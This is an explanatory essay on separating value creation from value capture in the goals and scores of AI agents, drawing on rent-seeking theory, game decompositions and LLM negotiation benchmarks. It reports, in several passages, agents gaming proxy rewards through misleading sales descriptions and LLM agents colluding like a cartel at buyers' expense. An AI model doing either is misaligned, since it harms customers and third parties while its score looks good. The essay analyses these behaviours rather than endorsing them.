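# Telling Value Creation from Value Capture in the Objectives of AI Agents

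## What is the difference between creating value and capturing it?

In economics, creating value means leaving people as a whole better off, and capturing value means gaining at someone else's expense. A baker who turns a pound's worth of flour and labour into a loaf worth three pounds to a customer creates value. A pickpocket captures value by taking someone else's money. Most commerce does some of both, since the baker must also set a price, and all of that money comes from the customer.

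Economists developed much of the theory between the 1960s and the 1990s, with monopolies, tariffs and lobbying in mind. It applies to artificial intelligence because firms have begun to give commercial work to AI agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that take actions towards a goal for someone. An agent may negotiate a contract, write advertisements or run a shop. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Developers and owners usually judge such an agent by profit, sales, the price of a deal or people's approval. Each of these measures can rise because the agent made people better off or because it moved value from others to its principal, so the score alone does not show how much of the gain is new value. Capture is not always a fault, since a loyal agent has to do some of it.

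### One sale, worked through

Suppose a seller can supply an item at a cost of 40, and a buyer values it at 100, the most he would pay for it. The surplus of the trade is the item's value to the buyer minus its cost to the seller, which is 60 here. It is also called the joint surplus, because it equals the sum of the two sides' gains. At a price of 50, the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 50. At a price of 80, the seller gains 40 and the buyer gains 20. Raising the price from 50 to 80 is a transfer, which moves 30 from the buyer to the seller without creating any value.

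Suppose instead that the seller finds a second buyer who values the item at 130, and sells it to her for 80. The surplus is now 90, so the search created 30. Compared with a sale to the first buyer at 50, the first buyer is 50 worse off because he goes without, the second buyer is 50 better off, and the seller is 30 better off, for a net gain of 30. Haggling reduces the surplus. If the seller and the first buyer each spend 10 worth of time arguing before they settle on 80, only 40 of the original 60 is left.

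| What happens | Seller's gain | First buyer's gain | Second buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 50 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| Sale at 80 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Sale to the second buyer at 80 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Sale at 80 after both sides spend 10 on haggling | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

The seller makes 40 whether he gets a higher price out of the first buyer or finds a buyer who has more use for the item, and someone who sees only his accounts can't tell which he did. Haggling used up a third of the surplus but still left him 20 better off than selling at 50 without haggling.

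A change is positive-sum if the gains exceed the losses, zero-sum if they cancel and negative-sum if the losses are larger. Which of these applies depends on the baseline, the situation we compare the change with. Compared with no trade, the sale after haggling is positive-sum, because it yields 40 instead of zero. Compared with a sale at 50 without haggling, it is negative-sum by 20. Two people with different baselines can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the seller created value.

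A sale may affect people other than the buyer and seller. If making the item pollutes a stream and costs the people downstream 15, and nobody compensates them, the sale has an externality, an effect on others for which the actor neither pays nor receives payment. The joint surplus is still 60, but welfare, the sum of gains and losses over everyone affected, rises by only 45. For an AI agent, a third party is anyone affected by the agent who is neither its principal nor the one instructing it. If an agent makes this sale, the buyer and the people downstream are both third parties.

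Value creation is an action's positive effect on welfare. Value capture is the part of an agent's gain that matches someone else's loss. Some losses benefit nobody, and economists call these deadweight losses. For example, if the seller holds out for 110 and the buyer walks away, the whole 60 disappears.

Adding up money in this way ignores who gains and who loses. A transfer of 30 from a poor buyer to a rich seller counts as zero, even though it may matter. *The Green Book 2026*, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, takes a wider view of social value, which includes health, the environment and distributional effects as well as financial returns.

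### Why capture is not always wrong

Some capture is unavoidable, because the 60 has to go to someone and any price between 40 and 100 leaves both sides better off than no sale. A selling agent that volunteered the lowest acceptable price would serve its principal badly, as would a human estate agent who did the same. The prospect of capture also encourages creation, since the seller would have had little reason to look for the second buyer if that buyer were to keep all of the extra 30.

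Rivalry between sellers is harder to judge, because a competitor can profit from taking a customer whether welfare rises or falls. Suppose a firm with costs of 60 sells to the first buyer at 80, and a competitor with costs of 40 wins the customer with a price of 70. The old supplier loses its profit of 20, the buyer gains 10 and the competitor earns 30. The old supplier's loss offsets two thirds of the competitor's gain, but welfare still rises by 20 because the item now costs 40 to supply instead of 60. Now suppose the competitor also has costs of 60, charges the same 80, and wins the customer with an advertisement that costs 5 and tells him nothing useful. The competitor earns 15, the old supplier loses 20, and welfare falls by 5.

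Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, called this the business-stealing effect and worked out when it makes profit a misleading guide. In their basic model every firm pays a fixed cost to enter a market, all firms sell the same product, and the price stays above the cost of making one more unit. If N firms are in the market and each produces q, a further entrant changes welfare by approximately

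π + N × (P − c′) × dq/dN

where π is the entrant's profit, P the price, c′ the cost of one more unit, and dq/dN the change in each firm's output when another firm arrives. If the entrant takes business from the others, dq/dN is negative, and the entrant's profit overstates what it contributes. The overstatement equals the margin on the units that the other firms stop making.

The excess can be large. In their example with a straight-line demand curve, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and twenty-six enter where eight would be best. The harm is smaller than one might expect from these counts. The market loses 7.8 percent of the potential surplus with seven firms and 3.8 percent with twenty-six.

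The result also depends on its assumptions. If firms take the market price as given, price equals the cost of one more unit, the second term is zero, and free entry brings the right number of firms even though each entrant takes sales from the rest. If customers like variety, an entrant with a different product creates a benefit that it does not collect as profit, and there may be too few firms. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, showed that there are always too few when entry increases rivals' business. So one cannot tell from the profit figure whether there are too many firms or too few. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, an early attempt to measure the error, used advertising prices, station numbers and listening in 135 American metropolitan markets.

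In Mankiw and Whinston's bleakest case, every firm that enters the market joins a cartel that holds total output at the monopoly level. A new firm therefore adds no output and takes a share of the existing profit. Firms keep entering until their set-up costs have used up all of that profit.

### Rent-seeking: when the contest uses up the prize

That last case is an example of rent-seeking, which means spending effort or resources to obtain a transfer instead of producing something. Econlib's entry *Gordon Tullock* defines a rent, in this sense, as the amount a producer receives beyond the minimum he would have accepted to produce.

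The idea came from a puzzle about the harm of monopoly. In the 1950s economists measured that harm by its deadweight loss, the trades that a high price prevents, and treated the monopolist's extra profit as a harmless transfer. Their estimates were tiny, with two for the United States at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008), Tullock found it odd that practices economists normally deplore should cost so little. His explanation was that a transfer attracts spending. He later gave an example in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003). A firm that can win a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to force out its competitors will spend the $99. Proper accounts then show a profit of $1, so a statistician who looks at the profit concludes that the monopoly hardly matters.

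Tullock's other example was theft. The money in a stolen wallet is a transfer, but the thief spends time and tools to get it, and the owner spends money on locks. In *Theft as a Paradigm for Departures from Efficiency*, Usher (1987) counted four costs: the thief's labour, the victim's defensive labour, property damage, and deadweight loss. In *The Cost of Transfers*, Tullock (1971) applied the same reasoning to bargaining. The 20 that the buyer and seller spent on haggling is a cost of this kind. As Tollison (2012) describes it in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, people who spend real resources to capture a transfer turn it into a social cost.

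The term "rent-seeking" comes from Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), a study of import licences. When a government limits imports, licences become valuable, and firms compete for them in ways that depend on how officials hand them out. If officials allot licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms build capacity that stands idle. If they divide licences among all applicants, too many small importers start up. If they decide case by case, businessmen travel to the capital, hire officials' relatives or pay bribes.

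Her model can be used to measure the waste. Suppose that a farm worker earns 1, that distributing the permitted imports takes 100 people, and that distribution brings in 300 because licences keep imports scarce. Workers leave the farms to seek licences until 300 people share that income and each earns 1, the same as on a farm. Only 100 are needed, so the other 200 contribute nothing, and if each would have grown food worth 1, the country loses 200. The rents are also 200, which is the income of 300 less the 100 that the necessary distributors could have earned on farms. In this model, the rents equal the value of what people waste in pursuing them.

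Krueger put the rents at 7.3 percent of national income in India in 1964, and those from import licences alone at about 15 percent of national product in Turkey in 1968. These figures measure the rents available, which equal the waste only if people used up their full value competing for them. David Henderson, in his encyclopedia entry on rent-seeking, points out that Krueger did not estimate how much of the rents people used up. He adds that Tullock himself came to think, tentatively, that spending on rent-seeking in democracies is not very large.

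Another of Krueger's observations does not depend on the numbers. People mostly do not see themselves as rent seekers, and firms seldom specialise in rent seeking; they do it alongside ordinary production and trade. Looking for bad intentions or a separate class of bad firms will therefore miss most of it.

Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, extended the argument from licences to enterprise in general. He defined entrepreneurs as people who are ingenious at adding to their own wealth, power and prestige, whether or not anyone else benefits. Their enterprise is productive when it brings useful innovations and unproductive when it diverts wealth without adding to it. It can also be destructive, as when medieval barons fought over one another's lands and castles. Those wars produced many innovations in armour, castles and artillery, so innovation alone does not show that an activity creates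 value. Litigation could serve the same purpose as war. The operators of two dams on one river sued each other from the thirteenth century until the early fifteenth, when the upstream operator ran out of money for court fees.

Many of Baumol's cases involve both creating and capturing value. Cistercian monks improved water mills and built many more, then sued to stop their neighbours from using animal-driven mills. The hope of a monopoly may have been one reason they built the mills.

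He argued mainly that societies differ less in how much enterprising talent they have than in where their rules direct it, by setting the relative rewards for inventing, suing and fighting. He drew his evidence from Rome, China and medieval Europe and did not consider it conclusive. He advised changing the rules rather than people's goals, because policymakers are poor at changing goals.

### What an AI agent's score adds together

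Developers can partly design an AI agent's goal, too. A language model is a large neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to software that lets it act. The model receives a goal and a description of the situation and produces an action, such as an email, a price or a click on a web page. The software carries out the action and reports the result, and the cycle repeats. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model tries a task, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. When they cannot measure what they want, they use a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. A benchmark gives different models the same tasks and ranks them by their scores.

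*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The agent could do this by selling better goods or at the expense of customers and rivals. Profit is what the principal receives minus what the principal pays, so it includes other people's losses only if a law, a refund or a lost customer turns them into a cost for the principal. The price of a deal is an even narrower measure. A selling agent scored on price does 30 better by raising it from 50 to 80, even though the extra 30 is only a transfer from the buyer to the seller.

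An agent can increase sales while making people worse off overall. If its misleading description persuades someone to pay 50 for an item that is worth 30 to him and costs 40 to supply, the agent records revenue of 50 and a profit of 10. The buyer is 20 worse off, so the two together lose 10. Approval is also an unreliable measure of value when the person giving it does not bear the harm or has not yet noticed it. Reinforcement learning carries this problem into the model's behaviour, because when two actions earn the same reward, training gives the model no reason to prefer the one that creates value.

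A better-chosen reward would help, but it may not be enough. Hadfield and Koh compare a reward to a contract, which can never cover every circumstance, and warn that developers cannot be sure what a trained agent is actually pursuing. Loyalty to the principal is not enough either. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents that faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. They add that cooperation between agents can also be a problem, as when competing sellers collude.

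Making negotiation easier could lead to more value creation or more value capture. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect personal AI assistants to bargain with one another at very high frequency, and suggest that the computing power this takes could be seen as used to reach agreement and match preferences. That is plausible for some of it. In their example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for a payment from the other. If the room goes to the traveller who values it more, the exchange has created value. Computing power that only shifts the price of a deal both sides would have made anyway is closer to Tullock's $99.

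Principals can also compete through the design of their agents. A principal often does better with a negotiator who is less eager to agree than he is, and Hadfield and Koh point out that an AI agent's preferences are, in principle, easier to choose than a human representative's. They suggest this could lead to a race to the bottom that destroys surplus. In the sale above, a seller's agent that refuses any price below 80 may win its principal an extra 30. But if the buyer's agent refuses any price above 60, there is no sale and the surplus of 60 is lost.

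## Can an agent's gain be split into a created part and a captured part?

An agent's gain can be split into a created part and a captured part, but only after someone chooses a baseline, a list of the people who count, a period and a unit of measurement. The split depends on these choices. Economists and game theorists have three tools for making it: an accounting identity, a way of dividing a two-player game into a shared part and an opposed part, and a model of how much rivals waste when they fight over a prize. The tools measure slightly different things and sometimes give conflicting results.

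### Subtracting what happens to everyone else

The change in welfare equals the agent's gain plus the change for everyone else. Rearranging gives

agent's gain = change in welfare − change for everyone else

where the agent's gain means what its principal gains. Suppose a shop's selling agent earns the shop 10 more than before, while a rival loses 8 and customers lose 5. Welfare changes by 10 − 8 − 5 = −3, and the identity reads 10 = −3 + 13. The agent created nothing. Its whole gain of 10 matches losses to others, and the remaining 3 of those losses went to nobody.

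If the rival still loses 8 but customers gain 6, welfare rises by 8 and the identity becomes 10 = 8 + 2, so the agent seems to have created 8 and captured 2. But the rival lost 8. The captured part is only 2 because the customers' gain offsets most of the rival's loss, and the identity gives no basis for deciding whether it should. In the earlier example of the seller who found a second buyer, the first buyer lost 50 and the second gained 50, so the identity records no capture at all. The identity is therefore a sound way to tell whether an action created value, but it does poorly at showing who lost from it.

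The remedy is to record each party's gains and losses separately. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), a simulation of trade under different data laws, reports separate figures for buyers' surplus, sellers' surplus and harm to third parties. A reader can then see whether a law raised welfare by improving matching or reducing harm, or only shifted money between buyers and sellers.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) applied similar accounting to negotiations in which people could use AI help. It added the changes in the sender's and the recipient's payouts for each accepted trade, and found that trades that began with an AI-assisted proposal produced more joint surplus than those people proposed unaided. Joint surplus alone does not show whether the users took some of their gain from people without help. In games where an AI delegate could make the proposals, people who did not use it earned more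 on average than those who did. But finding out whether non-users lost anything requires comparing them with people in games without AI, not just with users in the same games, and the study set up that comparison too.

The identity also holds for small changes. A firm that maximises profit expands until a little more activity adds nothing to its profit, so at that point the whole welfare effect of expanding slightly further falls on other people. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses this in a model of risky AI. It subtracts the private return from the total effect on welfare, which leaves three effects: one through prices, one through the way risk changes incentives, and the direct expected loss.

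### Dividing a game into a shared part and an opposed part

The identity needs an outcome to measure. A game, in the mathematical sense, is a table that gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices, so it also covers what the players could have done. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, showed that any such table for two players is the sum of a team game, in which both receive the same, and a zero-sum game. There is only one way to do it. If A is the first player's payoff and B the second's, then

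A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2

B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2

Take two sellers who can each spend their effort on improving their product or on attacking the other's business.

| First seller | Second seller | Payoffs | Shared part, for each | Opposed part, for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | 6, 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Improves | Attacks | 1, 8 | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| Attacks | Improves | 8, 1 | 4.5 | +3.5 |
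| Attacks | Attacks | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the second seller improves, attacking raises the first seller's payoff by 2, from 6 to 8. The shared part falls by 1.5 and the opposed part rises by 3.5, so the first seller gains more from getting ahead of the second than it loses from the smaller total. These changes are the same if the second seller attacks. Each seller therefore does better by attacking whatever the other does, and both end up with 3.

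The accounting identity gives 2 = −3 + 5 for the same attack, because the attacker gains 2, total welfare falls by 3 and the rival loses 5. Both methods show the fall in the total, but Kalai and Kalai's split assigns the attacker only half of it. The difference matters more when nobody is hurt. If a seller finds a way to earn 4 more and its rival neither gains nor loses, the identity counts all 4 as created, whereas the split puts 2 in the shared part and 2 in the opposed part. The opposed part measures relative advantage, so an auditor who read it as capture would penalise harmless improvements.

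Kalai and Kalai also use the split to calculate a cooperative-competitive, or "coco", value for the whole game. Each player's value is the best result in the team game plus what that player can guarantee itself in the zero-sum game. For the two sellers, the best team result is 6, when both improve. In the zero-sum game, a seller that attacks gets at least 0, and its rival can hold it to 0 by attacking too. The coco value is therefore 6 + 0 = 6 for each seller. The sellers need a binding agreement to reach it, because each would gain 2 by breaking a promise to improve.

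Neither seller attacks under such an agreement, but the threat of attack can still shift money from one to the other. Suppose the first seller is better at attacking, so mutual attack leaves it with 4 and its rival with 2. The best shared result is still 6 each, but the first seller can now guarantee itself 1 in the opposed game, and the value becomes (7, 5). Both sellers improve their products, and the weaker one pays the stronger one 1 because the stronger one could do more harm. One of the five axioms from which Kalai and Kalai derive the value requires that an extra option never lower a player's value, and the ability to attack is an extra option. The value is a reasonable prediction of how two hard bargainers would settle, but it doesn't separate what a player earns by improving its product from what it gets through threats.

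All this depends on transferable utility, the assumption that players can pay each other in money and that a unit of money is worth the same to both. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One makes $3 per customer and the other $1, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. If the less profitable vendor moves to the airport, the total rises from $400 to $680, but its own profit falls to $80. The value assigns them $440 and $240, respectively, which they can reach if the vendor at the beach pays the other $160.

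Some of the extra $280 may be captured rather than created. Only $80 of it comes from serving the airport. The other $200 arises because 100 beach customers now buy from the vendor with the larger margin. If that vendor has lower costs, welfare rises. If it charges more, some of the money came from the customers, whose payoffs are not in the table.

The figures in the table must also be the principals' gains, which can differ from the agents' scores. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood) gives the example of two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a beach road. When the cars take different roads, their scores add up to 8 whichever car takes the motorway, but their passengers' payoffs add up to 6 in one case and 10 in the other. Even if each agent ranks outcomes as its principal does, agents that maximise their combined score can miss the best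 total for the principals, because the scores may give people different weights.

The simple formula does not apply to more than two players, so *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) uses the value only for two-player games. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a value for any number of players that agrees with Kalai and Kalai's when there are two. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the idea to many-player games that unfold over time.

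A different decomposition shows why an observer can't tell creation from capture by watching an agent's choices alone. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, separate out a "non-strategic" part of each game, made up of payoffs that a player receives regardless of its own choice. In the sellers' game, each payoff equals 6, plus 2 if the seller attacks, minus 5 if its rival attacks. The −5 is non-strategic because the seller who suffers it cannot change it. If it were +5, the "attack" would be an innovation that also helps the rival, yet each seller would still gain exactly 2 by choosing it. An agent trained on its own profit would have the same reason to act in both markets, although its action does harm in one and good in the other, so an observer has to measure the effect on the rival directly.

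### How much a contest destroys

Hwang and Rey-Bellet also show that contests for a fixed prize have the same incentives as a zero-sum game, even though the contestants' total shrinks as they spend. Tullock's model of rent-seeking predicts by how much. In its simplest form, n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of total spending. A rival that spends x while the others together spend Y expects to gain

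V × x/(x + Y) − x

One more unit of spending raises the expected prize by V × Y/(x + Y)² and costs 1, so the rival stops where these are equal. If all the rivals are alike, Y = (n − 1)x, and each spends

x = V(n − 1)/n²

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rival can gain by changing only their own choice. When n rivals compete for a prize worth V, they spend V(n − 1)/n in total. With two rivals and a prize of 100, each spends 25 and together they waste 50. With five, each spends 16 and together they waste 80.

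Each of the five rivals still expects a profit of 4, so each has reason to enter the contest. Without the fifth, the other four would have spent 75 and shared an expected profit of 25. After the fifth enters, those four share 16. The newcomer gains 4 and the others lose 9, so by the accounting identity welfare falls by 5.

People in laboratory experiments waste even more than this. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that across 30 experiments with contests of this type, average spending was 72 percent above the prediction. In some experiments, participants lost money on average. Some seem to enjoy winning for its own sake, since those who spend money in a contest with no prize also spend more when there is one. Other explanations for the overspending include mistakes, impulsiveness and a wish to do better than others. As the model predicts, total spending in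 the experiments does rise with the number of rivals.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, proved that players in a Nash equilibrium never together spend more than the prize is worth on average, even when the odds of winning respond very steeply to spending. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Tullock Contests*, found that evolutionarily stable behaviour in such a contest differs from the Nash equilibrium and may lead players to spend more than the prize is worth. If developers kept only the agents that beat their rivals, they might select for that kind of behaviour, though this is a conjecture.

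The formula counts all spending as waste, including research as well as bribes, but research can be useful. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, separates fights over monopolies or property, which a planner would stop, from contests for research prizes and contracts, which a planner might subsidise because the effort produces something useful. In his example of a monopoly with a straight-line demand curve, the ordinary deadweight loss is a quarter of the potential surplus, but the loss rises to three quarters if firms waste the entire monopoly profit on fighting for the position.

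### Baseline, parties and time

Whether a contest creates or destroys value can depend on the baseline. Suppose one firm values a prize at 100 and another at 20. In Corchón's version of the model, the firm that values the prize more spends more and wins five times in six. The prize is worth about 87 on average to the winner, and the two firms together spend about 17, which leaves 70. The contest creates 10 compared with a coin toss, which would yield 60 on average, but destroys 30 compared with giving the prize straight to the first firm, which would yield 100. Both baselines are valid. The coin toss is the right comparison if nobody can tell which firm values the prize more.

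The status quo can be a bad baseline when someone has already attacked. In the sellers' game, a seller that has been improving while its rival attacks has 1 and the rival has 8. If the first seller starts attacking too, it gains 2 and the rival loses 5. The identity splits this gain the same way as the gain from an unprovoked attack, although the rival is losing money that it made by attacking first. Measured against the outcome in which both improve, each seller has lost 3 and neither has captured anything.

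Economists usually estimate what a product is worth to its users while holding everyone else's use fixed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this method goes wrong if a popular product harms people who don't use it, because users may be paying partly to avoid that harm. In experiments with real incentives, college students' answers implied positive welfare from TikTok and Instagram by the usual measure, but negative welfare once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. Some users of a platform would rather it did not exist. An agent that sold more subscriptions to such a product would appear to be creating value, because each buyer is better off subscribing, given that everyone else does.

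The list of parties matters just as much. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents built on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource, under a rule with the same payoffs as Tullock's contest. In the two-agent case the resource was worth 2, so the formula gives equilibrium bids of 0.5. When the prompt asked the agents to maximize profit in the current round only, they settled at that equilibrium. When it described a longer game and explained that everyone would be better off if all bid less, they cut their bids sharply, to 0.1 and 0.2 in one round. They went on to approach the highest joint profit, which the study calls the social optimum.

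It is the optimum for the bidders. The bids are payments to whoever runs the resource, and if we count that operator, the total is 2 whatever the agents bid. By cooperating to keep bids low, the agents then transfer value from the operator to themselves. If the bids had been effort that benefited nobody, keeping them low would have saved real resources.

In another game from the study, two agents cut their quantities from 5 to 3.75 each. The game can be read as a market in which sellers with no production costs face a price of 15 minus the total quantity. On that reading, the agents cooperated as a cartel does, raising their joint profit from 50 to 56.25 while buyers lost about 21.9 and welfare fell by about 15.6.

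An analysis can count gains and losses only for the parties in one place. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a local service economy in which firms can replace workers with AI bought from a distant supplier, and it counts the payments to that supplier as a loss. The local and global accounts agree if the supplier charges only what the computing costs. If it charges more, its profit is a loss to the local economy but only a transfer within the world economy.

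The verdict can also depend on the period measured. Suppose an agent cuts prices for a year, so that its principal loses 8, a rival loses 12 and customers gain 20. Welfare is unchanged, and the agent has apparently transferred value to customers. The rival then closes and the agent raises its prices. In the second year the principal is 22 better off than before the price cut, customers are 20 worse off and the rival is 5 worse off. Over the two years the principal gains 14, the rival loses 17, customers break even and welfare falls by 3. Research leads to the opposite error, because its costs come before its benefits and measuring over a short period makes it look wasteful.

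The length of a contest also limits how much of the prize can be wasted. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) shows that the wasted share cannot exceed 1 − φ^L, where L is the smallest number of battles in which someone can win outright and φ is a constant between 0 and 1. A best-of-five contest can end after three battles, so L is 3. The limit rises towards the whole prize as L grows, but actual waste need not follow it, and does not in a tug-of-war, where a side wins by getting far enough ahead.

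### Is money the right unit?

A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and a buyer can be wrong about what a purchase will do for him. Either fact can turn an apparent gain into a loss.

One response is to weight each dollar by who gains or loses it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* measures human welfare by the logarithm of consumption, so an extra dollar counts for less as a person consumes more. On that scale, capturing $100 from someone who lives on $10,000 a year for someone who lives on $50,000 lowers total welfare even if no money is wasted, because the loss counts about five times as much as the gain.

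Weights also change how a game splits into shared and opposed parts. If each dollar matters twice as much to the second seller as to the first, attacking that seller while it improves still gains the attacker 2, but the shared part now falls by 4 instead of 1.5 and the opposed part rises by 6 instead of 3.5. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge a related limit, which is that their value assumes players care only about their average payoff in money, not about risk.

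Nobody can prove that a particular weight is correct, but an analyst can report the weight at which the verdict would change. If a principal gains $10 and customers lose $4, the net gain is $6, and welfare falls only if a dollar matters more than 2.5 times as much to the customers as to the principal. Such a large difference may be doubtful when the customers are other firms, but it is easy to believe when the agent sells loans to poor households and its principal's shareholders are well off.

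Mistaken buyers are harder to deal with, because the usual evidence of what something is worth to a person is what they chose to pay for it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes to make people's lasting capability to flourish the main measure of value, and to keep price, profit and consumer surplus as partial signals or constraints. Flourishing is closer to what most people care about, but it is much harder to measure. It also lacks a useful property of money, which is that transfers cancel automatically and whatever remains is value created or destroyed.

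For this reason, it makes sense to draw up the account in money first, with a line for each party, and then correct particular lines. In the earlier example, the buyer who paid 50 because of a misleading description should have −20 on his line, even though he agreed to the price. Someone has to judge that the item is worth only 30 to him, and an agent that could influence that judgement would profit from doing so. The correction is easiest to defend when the buyer makes it himself, after he has used the item and knows whether he would buy it again.

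## When AI agents negotiate, do they enlarge the deal or only their share?

AI agents do both, and the terms under negotiation determine how much they can do of each. When only the price is open, two agents can create value by agreeing whenever a deal is worthwhile, without taking too long. Anything else they do only moves money between their principals. When a deal has several terms, they can also create value by choosing better terms. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, the stronger models reached nearly all the worthwhile deals but still differed in how much of the surplus they won.

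### One price or several terms

In the earlier sale, the item cost the seller 40 and was worth 100 to the buyer. Economists call these figures reservation prices, the lowest the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. The range between them is the zone of possible agreement. If the deal still happens, a better negotiator changes only how the surplus of 60 is split.

When a deal has several terms, two sides that value them differently have something to trade. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which two agents divide two issues, A and B, of 100 units each. The first agent gets 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B. The second gets 1 for each unit of A and 2 for each unit of B. If they split both issues evenly, each scores 150, for a total of 300. If the first takes all of A and the second all of B, each scores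 200, for a total of 400. Each agent scores 50 points less with the even split, even though it looks fair.

Negotiators call this kind of exchange logrolling: each side gives way on what matters less to it in return for what matters more. If the first agent ends up with a units of A and b units of B, the joint surplus is

300 + a − b

and the first agent's own score is

2a + b

The first agent's score rises with every unit it gets, but the total rises by a point for each unit of A it gets and falls by a point for each unit of B. Suppose it starts from the even split, obtains the rest of A and keeps its half of B. It now scores 250 and the other agent 100, for a total of 350. By the accounting identity, 50 points of its 100-point gain are created and 50 are captured. If developers reward the agent for its own points, it has reason to prefer this outcome to the best one for the pair, which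 gives it only 200.

Some bundles contain items that both sides value equally, and dividing those items changes each side's share but not the total. In a case from *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a study that trained a model to negotiate, two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. The trained agent values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at nothing. Its partner values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. If the trained agent takes the books and its partner takes the hat, each gains 6 without giving up anything it wants. The balls add another 4 whoever takes them, so the total is 16 whether the agents take one each and draw 8 to 8 or the trained agent takes both and wins 10 to 6.

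### Which scores count the joint surplus?

Four recent tests cover both kinds of bargaining. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest, TERMS-Bench, in which agents negotiate a single price. Thirteen AI agents each went through the same 1,800 negotiations against a program. The researchers set the program's reservation price, urgency and bargaining style, and hid them from the agent. In some negotiations no price suited both sides, so the right choice was to walk away.

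*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) also studied negotiations over a single price, but had five leading models bargain with one another. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other, in 15,000 negotiations total.

Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba play 9,840 supply-chain negotiation games for *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. In each game, a buyer who knows how strong demand is bargains with a seller who doesn't. They have to agree on a quantity, which determines the total surplus, and a payment, which divides it.

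*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, a competition led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations with each other. The final round covered the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two contracts had several issues, so the agents could logroll, conceding on issues worth less to them in return for gains on issues worth more.

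| Study | Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Albayaydh and Zhao | Efficiency | Joint surplus, as a share of the largest possible |
| Zhang and colleagues | Surplus efficiency | The agent's own gain, as a share of the zone of possible agreement; a missed deal scores zero |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agreement rate, reported separately for cases with and without a worthwhile deal | The number of good deals and the number of bad ones, whatever their size |
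| Bergemann and colleagues | Surplus share | The agent's own share |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Deal rate | The number of deals, whatever their size |
| Liang and Xu | Share of first-best surplus | Joint surplus, with or without the cost of delay |
| Liang and Xu | Buyer share | The division between buyer and seller |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Value created | Joint surplus |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Value claimed and points earned | The agent's own gain |
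| Vaccaro and colleagues | Subjective value | The impression left on the other side, as an AI model rates it |

On TERMS-Bench, "surplus efficiency" means the share of the surplus that the agent wins for itself, averaged over the cases where a deal is worthwhile. The name is easy to misread, because economists usually call an outcome efficient when the total is as large as possible. The score equals the agent's agreement rate in those cases multiplied by its average share when it agrees. An agent that closes every worthwhile deal and wins 54 percent of the surplus therefore scores the same as one that closes 90 percent of them and wins 60 percent. If every deal offers the same surplus, the second agent and its partners lose a tenth of the joint surplus, while the first agent and its partners lose none.

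Showing this requires reporting the two factors separately, as Zhang and colleagues do. They found that the leading models close almost every feasible deal but still differ in how much surplus they extract. Among those models, higher surplus efficiency therefore mostly means taking a bigger share from the other side. On TERMS-Bench the other side is a program, so nobody loses. A firm that chose its negotiating agent by surplus efficiency would be choosing mainly for skill at capture. The firm may reasonably want that skill, but the score is not evidence that the agent will create more value.

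The researchers also calculated the best possible play against their program, to see how far each agent falls short. Here too, "best" means the policy that maximises the agent's own expected gain, which is not always the one that produces the largest joint surplus.

### Does tougher bargaining lose deals?

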